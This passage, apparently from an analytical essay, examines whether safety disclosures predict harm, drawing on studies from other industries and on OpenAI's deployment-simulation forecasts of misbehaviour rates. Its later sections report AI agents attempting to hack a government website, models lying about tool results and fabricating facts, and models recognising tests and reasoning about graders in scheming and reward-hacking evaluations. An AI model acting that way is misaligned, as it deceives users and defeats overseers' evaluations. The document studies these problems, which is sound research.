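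**Incidents found by outsiders** don't depend on a company's willingness to disclose them. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported in September that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. It called the attempts rudimentary and said they had apparently failed. It couldn't confidently link them to OpenAI, though they resembled activity it had recently attributed to the company's agents. Outsiders often have trouble attributing incidents. They may also search hardest for traces of developers that have already disclosed something, since they know what to look for, in which case incident counts would still partly reflect how open each developer is.

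**Harms that the statement didn't mention** can serve as what epidemiologists call a negative control. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a valid one. The thing under study must not affect the control outcome, and the control must be open to the same biases as the outcome of interest. The second condition is easy to get wrong. The statin study used stomach ulcers as its control for diabetes. People with ulcers usually see a doctor because of the pain, whereas diabetes is often found in routine screening, so extra screening could raise the diabetes count without changing the ulcer count.

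Ordinary security bugs in the developer's app might be a reasonable control for a warning about a model's hacking ability. The same researchers report app bugs and hacking by the model, but the model's ability to hack other systems doesn't cause the app bugs. Suppose reports of hacking by the model are twice as common for releases with the warning, and reports of app bugs are 1.5 times as common. If extra attention affects both equally, it accounts for a factor of 1.5, leaving a factor of about 1.3 (2 ÷ 1.5) attributable to the warning.

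Another control is to measure the same harm at a time or place the statement can't have affected. Researchers studying covid vaccines have looked at infections in the first two weeks after vaccination, before the body has made antibodies. For AI, a researcher could count hacking reports about a developer's older models after it warns about a new one. The older models haven't changed, so a jump in reports about them would suggest people had started looking harder.

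An omitted harm may be a poor control, because the developer may have tested for it, disliked the result and left it out. *Negative controls* warns that finding no link with the control can also mislead, because opposing biases can cancel out, and that finding a link doesn't show which bias caused it. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will count as no effect.

**A change in reporting law** can make incidents more likely to be reported without changing the models. If warnings predict incident reports before the law but not after it, differences in developers' openness probably explain the correlation. Comparing developers the law covers with those it doesn't would help rule out other changes at the time. California's SB 53 is poorly suited to this test because it introduced penalties for misleading statements at the same time as the duty to report, and the public will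 see only anonymized yearly summaries.

In *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020) counted monthly reports of adverse reactions to 11 substances for a year before and after European regulators put them on a list for extra monitoring. No substance showed a significant immediate increase in reports, but the researchers found a gradual increase afterwards. A study of AI reporting rules could use the same before-and-after comparison, but it should allow for slow effects. It should also repeat the analysis on sham dates, as Hoffman and colleagues did with drug alerts.

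The most useful approach is probably to compare different harms within one model, counting only serious incidents found by outsiders, although few incidents would qualify. Safeguards, cancelled releases and developers' earlier knowledge of incidents could still explain a correlation. Better statistics can't rule out these explanations without information that developers hold: test results with and without safeguards, a list of cancelled models, and the dates they discovered past incidents.

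### Forecasting incidents and judging disclosure

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes between wanting to predict an outcome accurately and wanting to influence it. A customer choosing a model mostly wants an accurate prediction, while a regulator deciding whether to require system cards wants to influence the outcome.

A customer can use a correlation between warnings and incidents without knowing its cause, as long as it adds to public knowledge and is likely to last. If a warning reveals a capability that the benchmarks missed, it is useful even if capability explains the whole correlation. Cancelled releases don't matter to customers, because nobody can buy those models. If a safeguard has removed the extra risk, a customer who gets the model with that safeguard has little reason to worry about the warning. But it matters whether the customer cares about incident *reports*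 or about harm. A correlation that comes from openness or attention is useful to a company worried about headlines, but not to an insurer that has to pay for damage whether or not it makes the news. A correlation that depends on openness could also disappear once every developer has to report.

The regulator needs to know how much harm would have occurred if developers had published nothing. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as an intervention that affects the outcome, and a system card can be studied in the same way. A correlation near zero could then be a sign that the warnings helped prevent incidents. In the example with 200 models, 28 incidents were avoided even though the customer learns almost nothing from a warning.

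*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows why accuracy is the wrong target for a regulator. It proves that forecasters can always find predictions that are well calibrated even though they influence events, but adds that such predictions aren't always desirable. A developer that forecasts a 40% chance of an incident and does nothing may be just as accurate as one that adds a safeguard and forecasts 12%.

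The regulator also has to separate the effect of publishing test results from the effect of testing. If the developers added the safeguard because of their own test results, and would have done so without publishing them, then disclosure prevented none of the 28 incidents. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the harm to users of developers that run similar tests but differ in whether they must publish the results.

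## Large-sample tests in other industries

In industries with longer records than AI, researchers have compared companies' climate commitments with their later emissions, cybersecurity warnings with later breaches, a chemical-industry safety pledge with later accidents, and workplace certificates with later injuries. The results range from a certificate associated with safer workplaces to a pledge whose signatories had more accidents than companies that did not sign.

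### Vague climate commitments

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, measured how much of what large companies promise about the climate is vague. In slides on the study, Bingler and colleagues describe a sample of 14,584 annual reports for the years 2010 to 2020, from about 1,500 companies in the MSCI World share index. They used ClimateBERT, a language model trained on two million paragraphs of climate-related text, to find the passages in which a company committed to climate action or described it, and to label each passage as specific or not. Their index is a simple fraction:

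cheap-talk index = non-specific commitments ÷ all commitments

Suppose a company makes ten promises. Six are vague, such as "to play our part in the transition", and four give a target and a date. Its index is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. If it repeats all ten the next year and adds ten new specific ones, the index falls to 0.3, although the company still makes the same six vague promises. A company whose only promise is vague scores 1, and a company with no promises has no score. The index also doesn't measure truthfulness, so a specific promise that the company never meant to keep counts as good disclosure.

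The researchers then compared the index with emissions, measuring each company against others in its sector and year. They found no link over the whole period. In 2017–2020, however, total emissions, including those of suppliers and customers, grew faster at companies with vaguer commitments, and a link that strong would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. For emissions from companies' own operations and the energy they buy, only one of two versions of the regression showed a link in those years. Companies may have started using vague promises to manage their reputations only once investors began to care about the climate. But the result holds in only four of the eleven years, so it could also be due to chance in how the data were divided.

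Even the 2017–2020 result isn't a prediction, because the index and the change in emissions are from the same year. A company writes its annual report after the year ends, so the people who drafted the promises may already have known that emissions had risen.

The comparison with bad news comes closer to a forecast. The news data came from RepRisk, a company that tracks environmental controversies, and the researchers scored them by severity, novelty and reach. They ran the comparison in both directions:

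| Comparison | 2010–2020 | 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| This year's bad news and this year's index | Linked (p = 0.02) | Linked (p = 0.03) |
| Last year's index and this year's bad news | Weakly linked (p = 0.08) | Linked (p = 0.01) |

(The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least that strong if none existed.)

Only the second row tests prediction, and its result over the full period falls short of the usual 5% significance threshold. The first row suggests another explanation for that result. An oil company might have a spill every year and respond to each one with vague promises about the environment. Each year's promises would come before the next year's spill, so the index would seem to predict spills, but anyone who had followed the news could have made the same forecast. The regression includes each company's emissions and how much of its report discusses the climate. As the researchers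 write it, the regression has no term for the previous year's bad news, whereas the baseline for AI releases includes a developer's earlier incidents.

The study also found that companies that publicly supported the guidelines of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, a voluntary framework, had a vagueness index about 0.03 higher than other companies. Companies that had announced an emissions target verified by an outside party were no less vague than the rest. But the index was about 0.06 lower for companies that Climate Action 100+, a group of large investors, had singled out for pressure (0.04 lower after controls for the companies' finances). *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (Bingler, 2022) also found that supporters of the voluntary guidelines mostly chose to report climate risks of little importance to investors.

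### Warnings about security breaches

American companies list the risks to their business in their annual reports, and a hacked company's last report before the attack shows what it was telling investors at the time. Wang, Rees and Kannan (2009), in *The Association between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk*, used such passages to classify companies by whether a breach followed. (A later version of the paper came out in a journal in 2013.)

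The researchers searched major newspapers and two technology sites for security breaches between 1997 and 2008. They found 62 listed companies with at least one breach and randomly picked 62 others without a reported breach. Many of the companies' reports didn't mention security, which left 77 passages on the subject, 43 of them from before a breach. Text-mining software sorted the passages into four clusters by vocabulary, and a decision tree, a set of branching rules learned from the data, matched the clusters with breaches. The clusters formed two groups, one containing action words such as "prevent" and "implement" and the other consisting almost entirely of nouns such as "disaster", "failure" and "loss".

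| Passage | Breach followed | No breach |
|---|---|---|
| Has action words | 7 | 20 |
| Only general warnings | 28 | 7 |

The tree classified 48 of these 62 passages correctly, or 77%, while always guessing "breach" would have been right 56% of the time. Action words appeared in 74% of the passages from companies without a breach and 20% of those from companies with one, a likelihood ratio of 3.7. This ratio is more useful here than the accuracy because the researchers deliberately collected far more breached companies than a random sample would contain. That inflates the breach rate but does not affect the ratio, which is calculated from separate rates for breached and unbreached companies.

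If 2% of all companies had a reported breach in a year, the estimate would fall to about 0.5% for a company whose text used action words and rise to about 6% for one that gave only general warnings. That would be a strong result for a few sentences of legal text, well above the 1.75 in the invented AI releases. Even so, about 94% of the companies with only general warnings would have no reported breach that year.

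I would put less weight on the ratio than its size suggests.

The 62 passages match the number used to build the tree, which left only 15 at a time for checking. In the example Wang and colleagues print, the tree got 12 of those 15 right, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 52% to 96%. They also chose the number of clusters that gave the fewest errors and formed the clusters from all 77 passages, so the 15 weren't entirely new to the procedure. They reported 79% accuracy on a larger sample of 300 companies, but 238 of those companies had no breach, so always guessing "no breach" would have been right about as often.

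Companies that wrote nothing about security appeared less likely to have a breach. When the researchers added these companies to the analysis, the tree grouped them with the companies that used action words, and about 85% of the combined group had no breach. If the silent companies were hiding something, verifiable-disclosure theory would predict more breaches among them. The most likely explanation is that a company with little worth stealing has little to disclose.

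Investors seem to have noticed the difference in wording only after a breach. Among 26 breaches, share prices did about four percentage points worse when the company had published only general warnings. All the breaches in the study came before the regulators' 2011 guidance, after which the link between warnings and breaches weakened.

### A chemical-industry pledge and pollution

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the American chemical industry, already poor, got worse, and in 1989 the industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt the programme, which has six codes covering more than 100 management practices, from pollution prevention to emergency planning.

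*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how little the codes constrained companies. Companies set their own targets, and a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less office paper. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment that no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

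King and Lenox treated membership as a yes-or-no statement and compared it with the toxic releases that American facilities must report by law. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and sector would normally release. A facility that released more than expected counted as a poor performer, even if a bigger one released more in total.

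Members were dirtier than non-members of the same size and sector, and they also tended to work in dirtier sectors. The pledge would therefore have misled a reader who took it as reassurance, but only slightly, because the correlation between membership and excess releases was just 0.08. Members' relative performance also improved more slowly after 1990, by about a tenth of the usual spread in firms' yearly changes. This difference was statistically significant, but it stopped being so when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, since few firms joined or left after 1990 and there was little to compare.

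The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period, so these findings do not mean that members polluted more in absolute terms. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than other companies did, which would make them look worse than they were.

The bigger problem is that companies chose whether to join. If the companies with the hardest pollution problems joined to get help, their slow progress is weak evidence about the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with instrumental variables. An instrument is something that makes a company more likely to join but doesn't affect the outcome in any other way. In their example, local pressure over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join. Dow's Louisiana plant would then become a member too, but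 the pressure in New Jersey wouldn't by itself clean it up. If plants that became members for such reasons go on to pollute less, the programme is probably the cause.

They found no such reduction. Across 18,850 yearly observations of plants between 1990 and 2001, the estimated effect of membership on pollution per employee ranged from a 2% cut to a 12% rise. In a later analysis of 3,278 plants, the same two researchers estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Both estimates depend on the instruments. The method would fail if Dow's engineers used in Louisiana what they had learned in New Jersey, because local pressure in one state would then affect pollution in the other.

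Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also doubted the production figures that King and Lenox had used to track the size of each plant. Plants reported output as a ratio to the previous year's, but a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might write 0.8, 8 or 80.

### The same pledge and accidents

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, asked whether the programme had made plants safer. They studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, which companies had to report to the government. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on the study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give the raw rates alongside the corrected ones:

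| | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Plants of non-member companies | 1.12 |
| Plants of member companies | 1.59 |
| Estimate for member plants with the programme | 1.32 |
| Estimate for the same plants without it | 4.31 |

Members had about 40% more accidents in the raw rates. Membership has a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.8, so without other information about a plant, the pledge was weak evidence of higher risk. Yet the researchers conclude that the programme prevented about three accidents per 100 member plants a year, a fall of 69%. Both can be true if the companies that joined ran much more dangerous plants to begin with. In that case, an insurer with no other information should have charged members more, while a regulator who believed the corrected estimate should have encouraged companies to join.

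There are reasons to doubt the 69% estimate. It is significant only at the 10% level, and the estimated fall in fatal accidents alone isn't significant. The 69% figure also implies that without the programme, member plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-member plants did. The study used as its instrument the share of a company's toxic releases covered by separate rules on hazardous air pollutants. Companies with a large share had to clean up anyway, so joining the programme cost them less. The researchers argue that filtering these chemicals out of the air has nothing to do with preventing explosions or falls. But a company with many hazardous pollutants may also handle more dangerous materials, and the study's statistical controls for pollution may not fully remove that difference.

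The researchers got a much smaller estimate with a simpler method, which matched member plants with similar non-member plants. By this estimate, the programme prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of about 29% measured against the members' actual rate. Matching can only adjust for recorded differences, though, so neither estimate is conclusive.

If the programme did reduce accidents but not pollution, the companies' own interests could explain why. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that preventing accidents lowers a company's liability and insurance costs, and that managers can prevent many of them just by paying attention. Cutting pollution takes expensive equipment, and many of the chemicals were unregulated, so a company gained little by releasing less of them.

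The trade association made outside certification compulsory in 2005. Until then, nobody had checked whether members kept their pledge. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 facilities of member and non-member companies from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' accidents after 2005 with the change among non-members, and found no statistically significant effect. Severe accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Certification might also have made membership a better signal of safety without preventing any accidents, for instance by discouraging careless companies from joining, and the comparison wasn't designed to detect that.

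### Certified workplaces and injuries

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, since replaced by ISO 45001. To earn a certificate, an employer had to show an auditor that it followed certain procedures, such as identifying hazards and investigating accidents, but not that it had a low injury rate. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) therefore examines whether certified workplaces are safer.

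Researchers combined records from large certification companies with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and found that workplaces certified to a safety standard tended to be safer. This was partly because the standard attracted employers that already had fewer injuries than comparable workplaces. BSI, a standards body that sells this kind of certification, says in its summary of the study that the researchers examined about 300 certified sites and that injury and illness cases fell by 20%.

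Both effects lower the number of injuries a forecaster should expect at a certified site. Suppose the average site has five injuries a year and the sites that go on to seek certification have 4.5. If certification then prevents 20% of those, certified sites end up with 3.6, which is 28% below average. In the chemical industry, by contrast, the more dangerous companies were the ones that joined Responsible Care. One plausible reason is that any member of the trade association could claim to follow Responsible Care, whereas a badly run workplace would have had to change a lot to pass a certification audit.

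*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on American stock markets and also found that safety improved after certification. The gains were larger where operations were complex and a fault in one part could spread quickly to others, which would also describe many AI agents. But every company in the sample chose when to seek a certificate. A company that has just decided to take safety seriously may seek certification, buy better equipment and retrain its staff in the same year, and the combined improvement will be attributed to the certificate.

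Employers also supply much of the injury data. A certified employer may record minor injuries more carefully, which would hide some of certification's benefit, or may discourage workers from reporting them, which would exaggerate it. The data do not support BSI's description of the evidence as conclusive.

### Round prices on eBay

Statements can be informative even when nobody audits them or fines people for false ones. Backus, Blake and Tadelis showed this in 2019 with asking prices on eBay listings where buyers could haggle. Sellers who asked for a round sum such as $100 received lower offers than sellers who asked for a precise sum close to it, but they sold sooner and more often. A round price signaled to buyers that the seller was in a hurry.

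Patient and impatient sellers can both choose either a round or a precise asking price, but each has a reason to signal honestly because they value an unsold item differently. Suppose a round price for a camera gives an 80% chance of selling it for $90, and a precise price gives a 60% chance of selling it for $100. An impatient seller who has no use for the camera, and would value it at $50 if it didn't sell, can expect $82 from the round price and $80 from the precise one, and so does better by revealing the hurry. A patient seller who would value the unsold camera at $80 can expect $88 from the round price and $92 from the precise one, and so does better by showing patience.

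The eBay reasoning applies to safety statements only where the developer of a dangerous model would rather have fewer, more cautious customers. That condition usually isn't met, because developers want customers to trust their models whether the models are dangerous or safe.

### Medical devices without clinical validation

AI-enabled medical devices may be the closest product to released AI models. Each has a maker, an authorisation date and, if something goes wrong, an official recall that names it. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* linked missing clinical validation, meaning no reported test on patients, to recalls of these devices.

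Missing information was a bad sign for diagnostic devices but a good one in the cybersecurity study, probably because readers can infer different things from it. A company might say nothing about hackers because it has little to protect, but every diagnostic device has patients whose results can be wrong, so a missing clinical test is hard to dismiss as irrelevant. For AI developers, a missing section on image abuse is uninformative if the model can't make images, but a missing hacking test is more suspicious if the model can operate a computer.

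A link between missing validation and recalls could have several explanations. Testing might have caught the faults, makers that skip tests might be careless in other ways, or recalls and missing tests might both be more common for certain types of device.

### When the statements were informative

| Statement | Specific? | Could outsiders check it? | Penalty if false | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
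| Climate commitments | Varied, and the index measures this | Rarely, when vague | Slight, when vague | More bad news for vaguer companies, though the link is weak |
| Passages on security risk | Some described actions | Not easily | Possible lawsuits | Fewer breaches where there were action words |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | No set targets | No | None in practice | More pollution and accidents among members |
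| OHSAS 18001 certificate | Named procedures | Yes, through an auditor | Loss of the certificate | Fewer injuries at certified sites |
| Round price on eBay | Yes | No need | A lower price | Quicker sales for less money |
| Clinical validation of a device | Named a test | Partly | Action by a regulator | More recalls where it was missing |

These cases differ in many other ways, so they can't establish which condition matters most. Specificity has the most consistent support. In both the climate and the security studies, companies that used more concrete language had somewhat better outcomes, although neither result is strong alone. Part of the reason may be that companies find it hard to describe measures they haven't taken. A lawyer can write "We may suffer attacks" in a minute, but usually can't describe a new monitoring system unless somebody has built one.

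The evidence on outside checking is mixed. The audited workplace certificate was informative, and the early chemical pledge, which nobody audited, was misleading. But accidents didn't detectably fall when the chemical industry later brought in auditors, who can confirm that a company has a safety procedure without confirming that it works.

Penalties are the hardest condition to judge, because none of these studies compares companies that faced a penalty with similar ones that didn't. King and Lenox suspected that Responsible Care failed because it lacked sanctions. They contrasted it with the nuclear industry's self-regulation, where a government regulator could step in and twice received the industry body's assessment of a plant. The comparison covers only two industries, and nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition.

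### What carries over to AI developers

The climate index would be easy to adapt. A researcher could calculate the share of vague safety claims in each system card and test whether that share predicts incidents. If 30 of the 74 claims that Khuu and colleagues found in the GPT-5 card were vague, the card would score 0.41. The researcher should calculate the index separately for each harm, so that precise figures about harmless topics don't offset vague claims about dangerous ones.

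The chemical industry's experience is a reason to treat general pledges with caution. The companies with the most dangerous products also have the most to gain from looking responsible, so outsiders who take an AI developer's signing of a voluntary code as a sign of safety may be mistaken. This would be difficult to test on AI developers because frontier AI has only a few large companies. In such industries, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note, nearly all the companies tend to join a programme at about the same time, which leaves nobody to compare them with. They chose to study Responsible Care partly because many chemical companies stayed out of it.

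The small number of companies is a problem for every other test as well. The accident study had 304 accidents and 1,867 companies, yet its estimate of a 69% reduction was only just significant at the 10% level. An AI study of nine frontier developers would have about 0.5% as many companies. Incidents may be more common per release than severe accidents are per plant, which would help, but releases from one developer aren't independent.

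Researchers could also follow a single chemical plant for up to 14 years as its owner joined or left the programme, with much the same equipment and often the same neighbours. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and the new version usually brings a new system card, new abilities and new users at once. Comparing a developer's releases over time therefore can't separate the statement from other changes as well as comparing a plant with its earlier self can, and King and Lenox learned very little even from the plant comparison.

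The studies may differ most in their outcome data. The pollution and accident studies used records that companies had to file regardless of what they had promised, with fixed thresholds such as one death or three people in hospital. The climate and security studies relied on news reports, as most research on AI incidents does, so their results are harder to trust. King and Lenox noted that the industry they studied was one of the most closely measured in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

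## Predicted misbehaviour rates checked after release

The companies in those studies made promises, issued warnings or earned certificates, but none of them forecast how often something would go wrong. OpenAI has tried to do this for its own models with deployment simulation, which replays past user conversations through an unreleased model to estimate how often it will misbehave once released. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI announced in June 2026, compares such estimates with what happened after three releases. These estimates are the closest thing to an AI safety forecast that has been checked against outcomes, though they cover misbehaviour in ordinary chats, not incidents.

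### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. Have a grader, another AI model with fixed instructions, check every reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
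5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were with the "Thinking" versions of these models and came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its products.

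The researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment and hate. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The researchers compared these forecasts with two simpler ones. One assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. The other used Challenging Prompts, a set of tests whose results OpenAI publishes in its system cards. The prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, and they cover nine of the forbidden-content categories. The researchers converted test scores into predicted rates by fitting a line to the scores and real rates of the three earlier models.

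### What "outcome-blinded" meant

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the announcement of the study, calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered". The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, more than six weeks after OpenAI had released the model. They first looked at the real rates on 21 April.

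The April forecasts were therefore outcome-blinded, meaning that the researchers fixed them before seeing the results. This prevents the most obvious kind of cheating, but nobody could have used those forecasts on release day. (Even the March date is a little doubtful. The paper puts the first registration before the release, but the GPT-5.4 system card is dated 5 March, and the measurement window, which was to open seven days after release, opened on 12 March.)

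After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes in the registered comparison. They had converted the Challenging Prompts scores incorrectly, and they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better, and they corrected and disclosed both.

| Stage | Simulation against "no change" | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
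|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts of 20 April | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After the corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The simulation never significantly beat the assumption that nothing would change. It did eventually beat Challenging Prompts, but the result was only narrowly significant. With nine categories, there are 512 ways to swap the two methods' scores, and 24 of them would favour the simulation at least as strongly as the actual scores did. The researchers say this result isn't confirmatory, because they corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts were the only ones made close to release. On average, they scored better than Challenging Prompts, though not significantly, and worse than the assumption of no change.

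### Hits and misses for GPT-5.4

These are six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
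| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

GPT-5.4 misreported or invented the results of its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation's forecast was within 5% of the new rate.

The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the behaviour would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast. The researchers admit that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

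The comparison with "no change" averages the log score over categories, so a few common misbehaviours dominate it. The simulation scored better than "no change" in 11 of the 20 categories but worse on average. If the fabricated facts category were excluded, its average would also have been better.

The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates (on a logarithmic scale) across 60 forecasts for three releases. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare, so even a crude forecast would correlate well with the real rates. The published GPT-5.4 rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

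The simulation came closer to the observed rate than the no-change forecast did in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. But a no-change forecast is bound to do badly in categories selected because their rates changed, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

However, "no change" is harder to beat than an outsider's forecast would be, because it relies on GPT-5.2's real rates, which outsiders can't measure and know only if OpenAI publishes them. Readers would have learned something even if OpenAI had published only the old model's rates, so a forecast can fail to beat "no change" and still add to public knowledge.

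### Thirteen changes in direction

The most widely quoted result is how often each method correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among the categories that Challenging Prompts cover, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 over three releases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%), close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

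The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the two percentages without mentioning the failed comparison with "no change" or the revision after release. Only four of the 13 cases come from the outcome-blinded GPT-5.4 forecasts, and the researchers worked out the other nine in retrospect.

Thirteen cases are too few to measure either method's accuracy precisely. A method that got 7 of 13 right could have a true accuracy from about 25% to 81%, and for 12 of 13 the range is about 64% to nearly 100%. The two methods disagreed in only five cases, and the simulation was right in all five. If the methods were equally good, one of them would be right in all five about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the five cases come from only two categories, extremism and violent wrongdoing.

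Extremism accounts for three of the five ties. GPT-5 and its three successors all had a perfect score on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, and the researchers counted that as a miss. The actual rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. Leaving out the ties, Challenging Prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases. If small changes count too, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. For GPT-5.4, each was right in 7 of 9.

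The perfect scores are a reason for caution about published results in general, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between models. Neither can a "low risk" rating given to every release. GPT-5.4 also passed every prompt about non-violent wrongdoing. From those results, the researchers' formula predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 11.4.

GPT-5.1 failed more of the Challenging Prompts on violent wrongdoing than GPT-5 had (4.1% compared with 1.8%), yet it helped with violent wrongdoing less often in real use. These prompts are hard cases for earlier models, and a new model can do worse on them while improving on everything else. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on Challenging Prompts don't represent average traffic.

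A small rise or fall in such a score may therefore mean little for ordinary use. This doubt applies to OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, which cites safer responses to "challenging requests drawn from production" as one sign that Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the study doesn't show that such scores are worthless. If incidents come disproportionately from difficult conversations, a test made of difficult prompts could predict incidents better than it predicts average behaviour. Nobody has checked this with OpenAI's scores.

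### Where the errors came from

A forecast could be wrong because people talked to GPT-5.4 differently from GPT-5.2, or because the simulation didn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate the two causes, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 after release, using its own conversations. These contained the messages users had actually sent to GPT-5.4, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation.

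With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the simulation was inaccurate mainly because they sampled replies through a different system from the one that serves customers, a problem they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging for the method, since engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict how users will change.

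Misbehaviour rates also drift while a model is in use. In the typical category, a single model's rate varied more from week to week than the rate changed from one model to the next. Some of that drift may come from adjustments OpenAI made after release, such as new standing instructions. With this much drift, small predicted differences between two models may not last long enough to matter.

The third registered hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more. An automated search of the GPT-5.4 conversations found none. At that rate, a new behaviour would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the researchers assumed that their search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. Their evidence for this assumption is one case, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. They found in retrospect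 that a search of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release.

### Models that recognise a test

Test scores may also fail to predict behaviour after release because models can often distinguish tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, its score will understate how often it misbehaves after release.

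OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The tests were recognisable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers searched the model's written reasoning for metagaming, which means reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it. This appeared in 62% of transcripts from tests for scheming, 76% of those from tests for reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly), and 0.12% of real conversations. An AI monitor judged that such reasoning often influenced what the model did in the tests, but the monitor only read the reasoning,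 so its judgement doesn't prove that the model would otherwise have acted differently.

Evaluation awareness probably doesn't explain why Challenging Prompts performed poorly, because its prompts come from real conversations. It is a bigger concern for the invented scenarios that developers and outside testers use to look for deception or sabotage. GPT-6 Astra recognised tests more often than earlier models did, and the testing organisation Apollo Research, quoted in Transformer, said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of the model "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". A published score of this kind can therefore be accurate but a poor guide to how the model will behave with customers.

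### A version outsiders can run

Only OpenAI can repeat the main study, because the conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who both work at OpenAI, tested WildChat, a substitute that anyone can download. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared misbehaviour rates in the graded replies with real rates in 19 categories.

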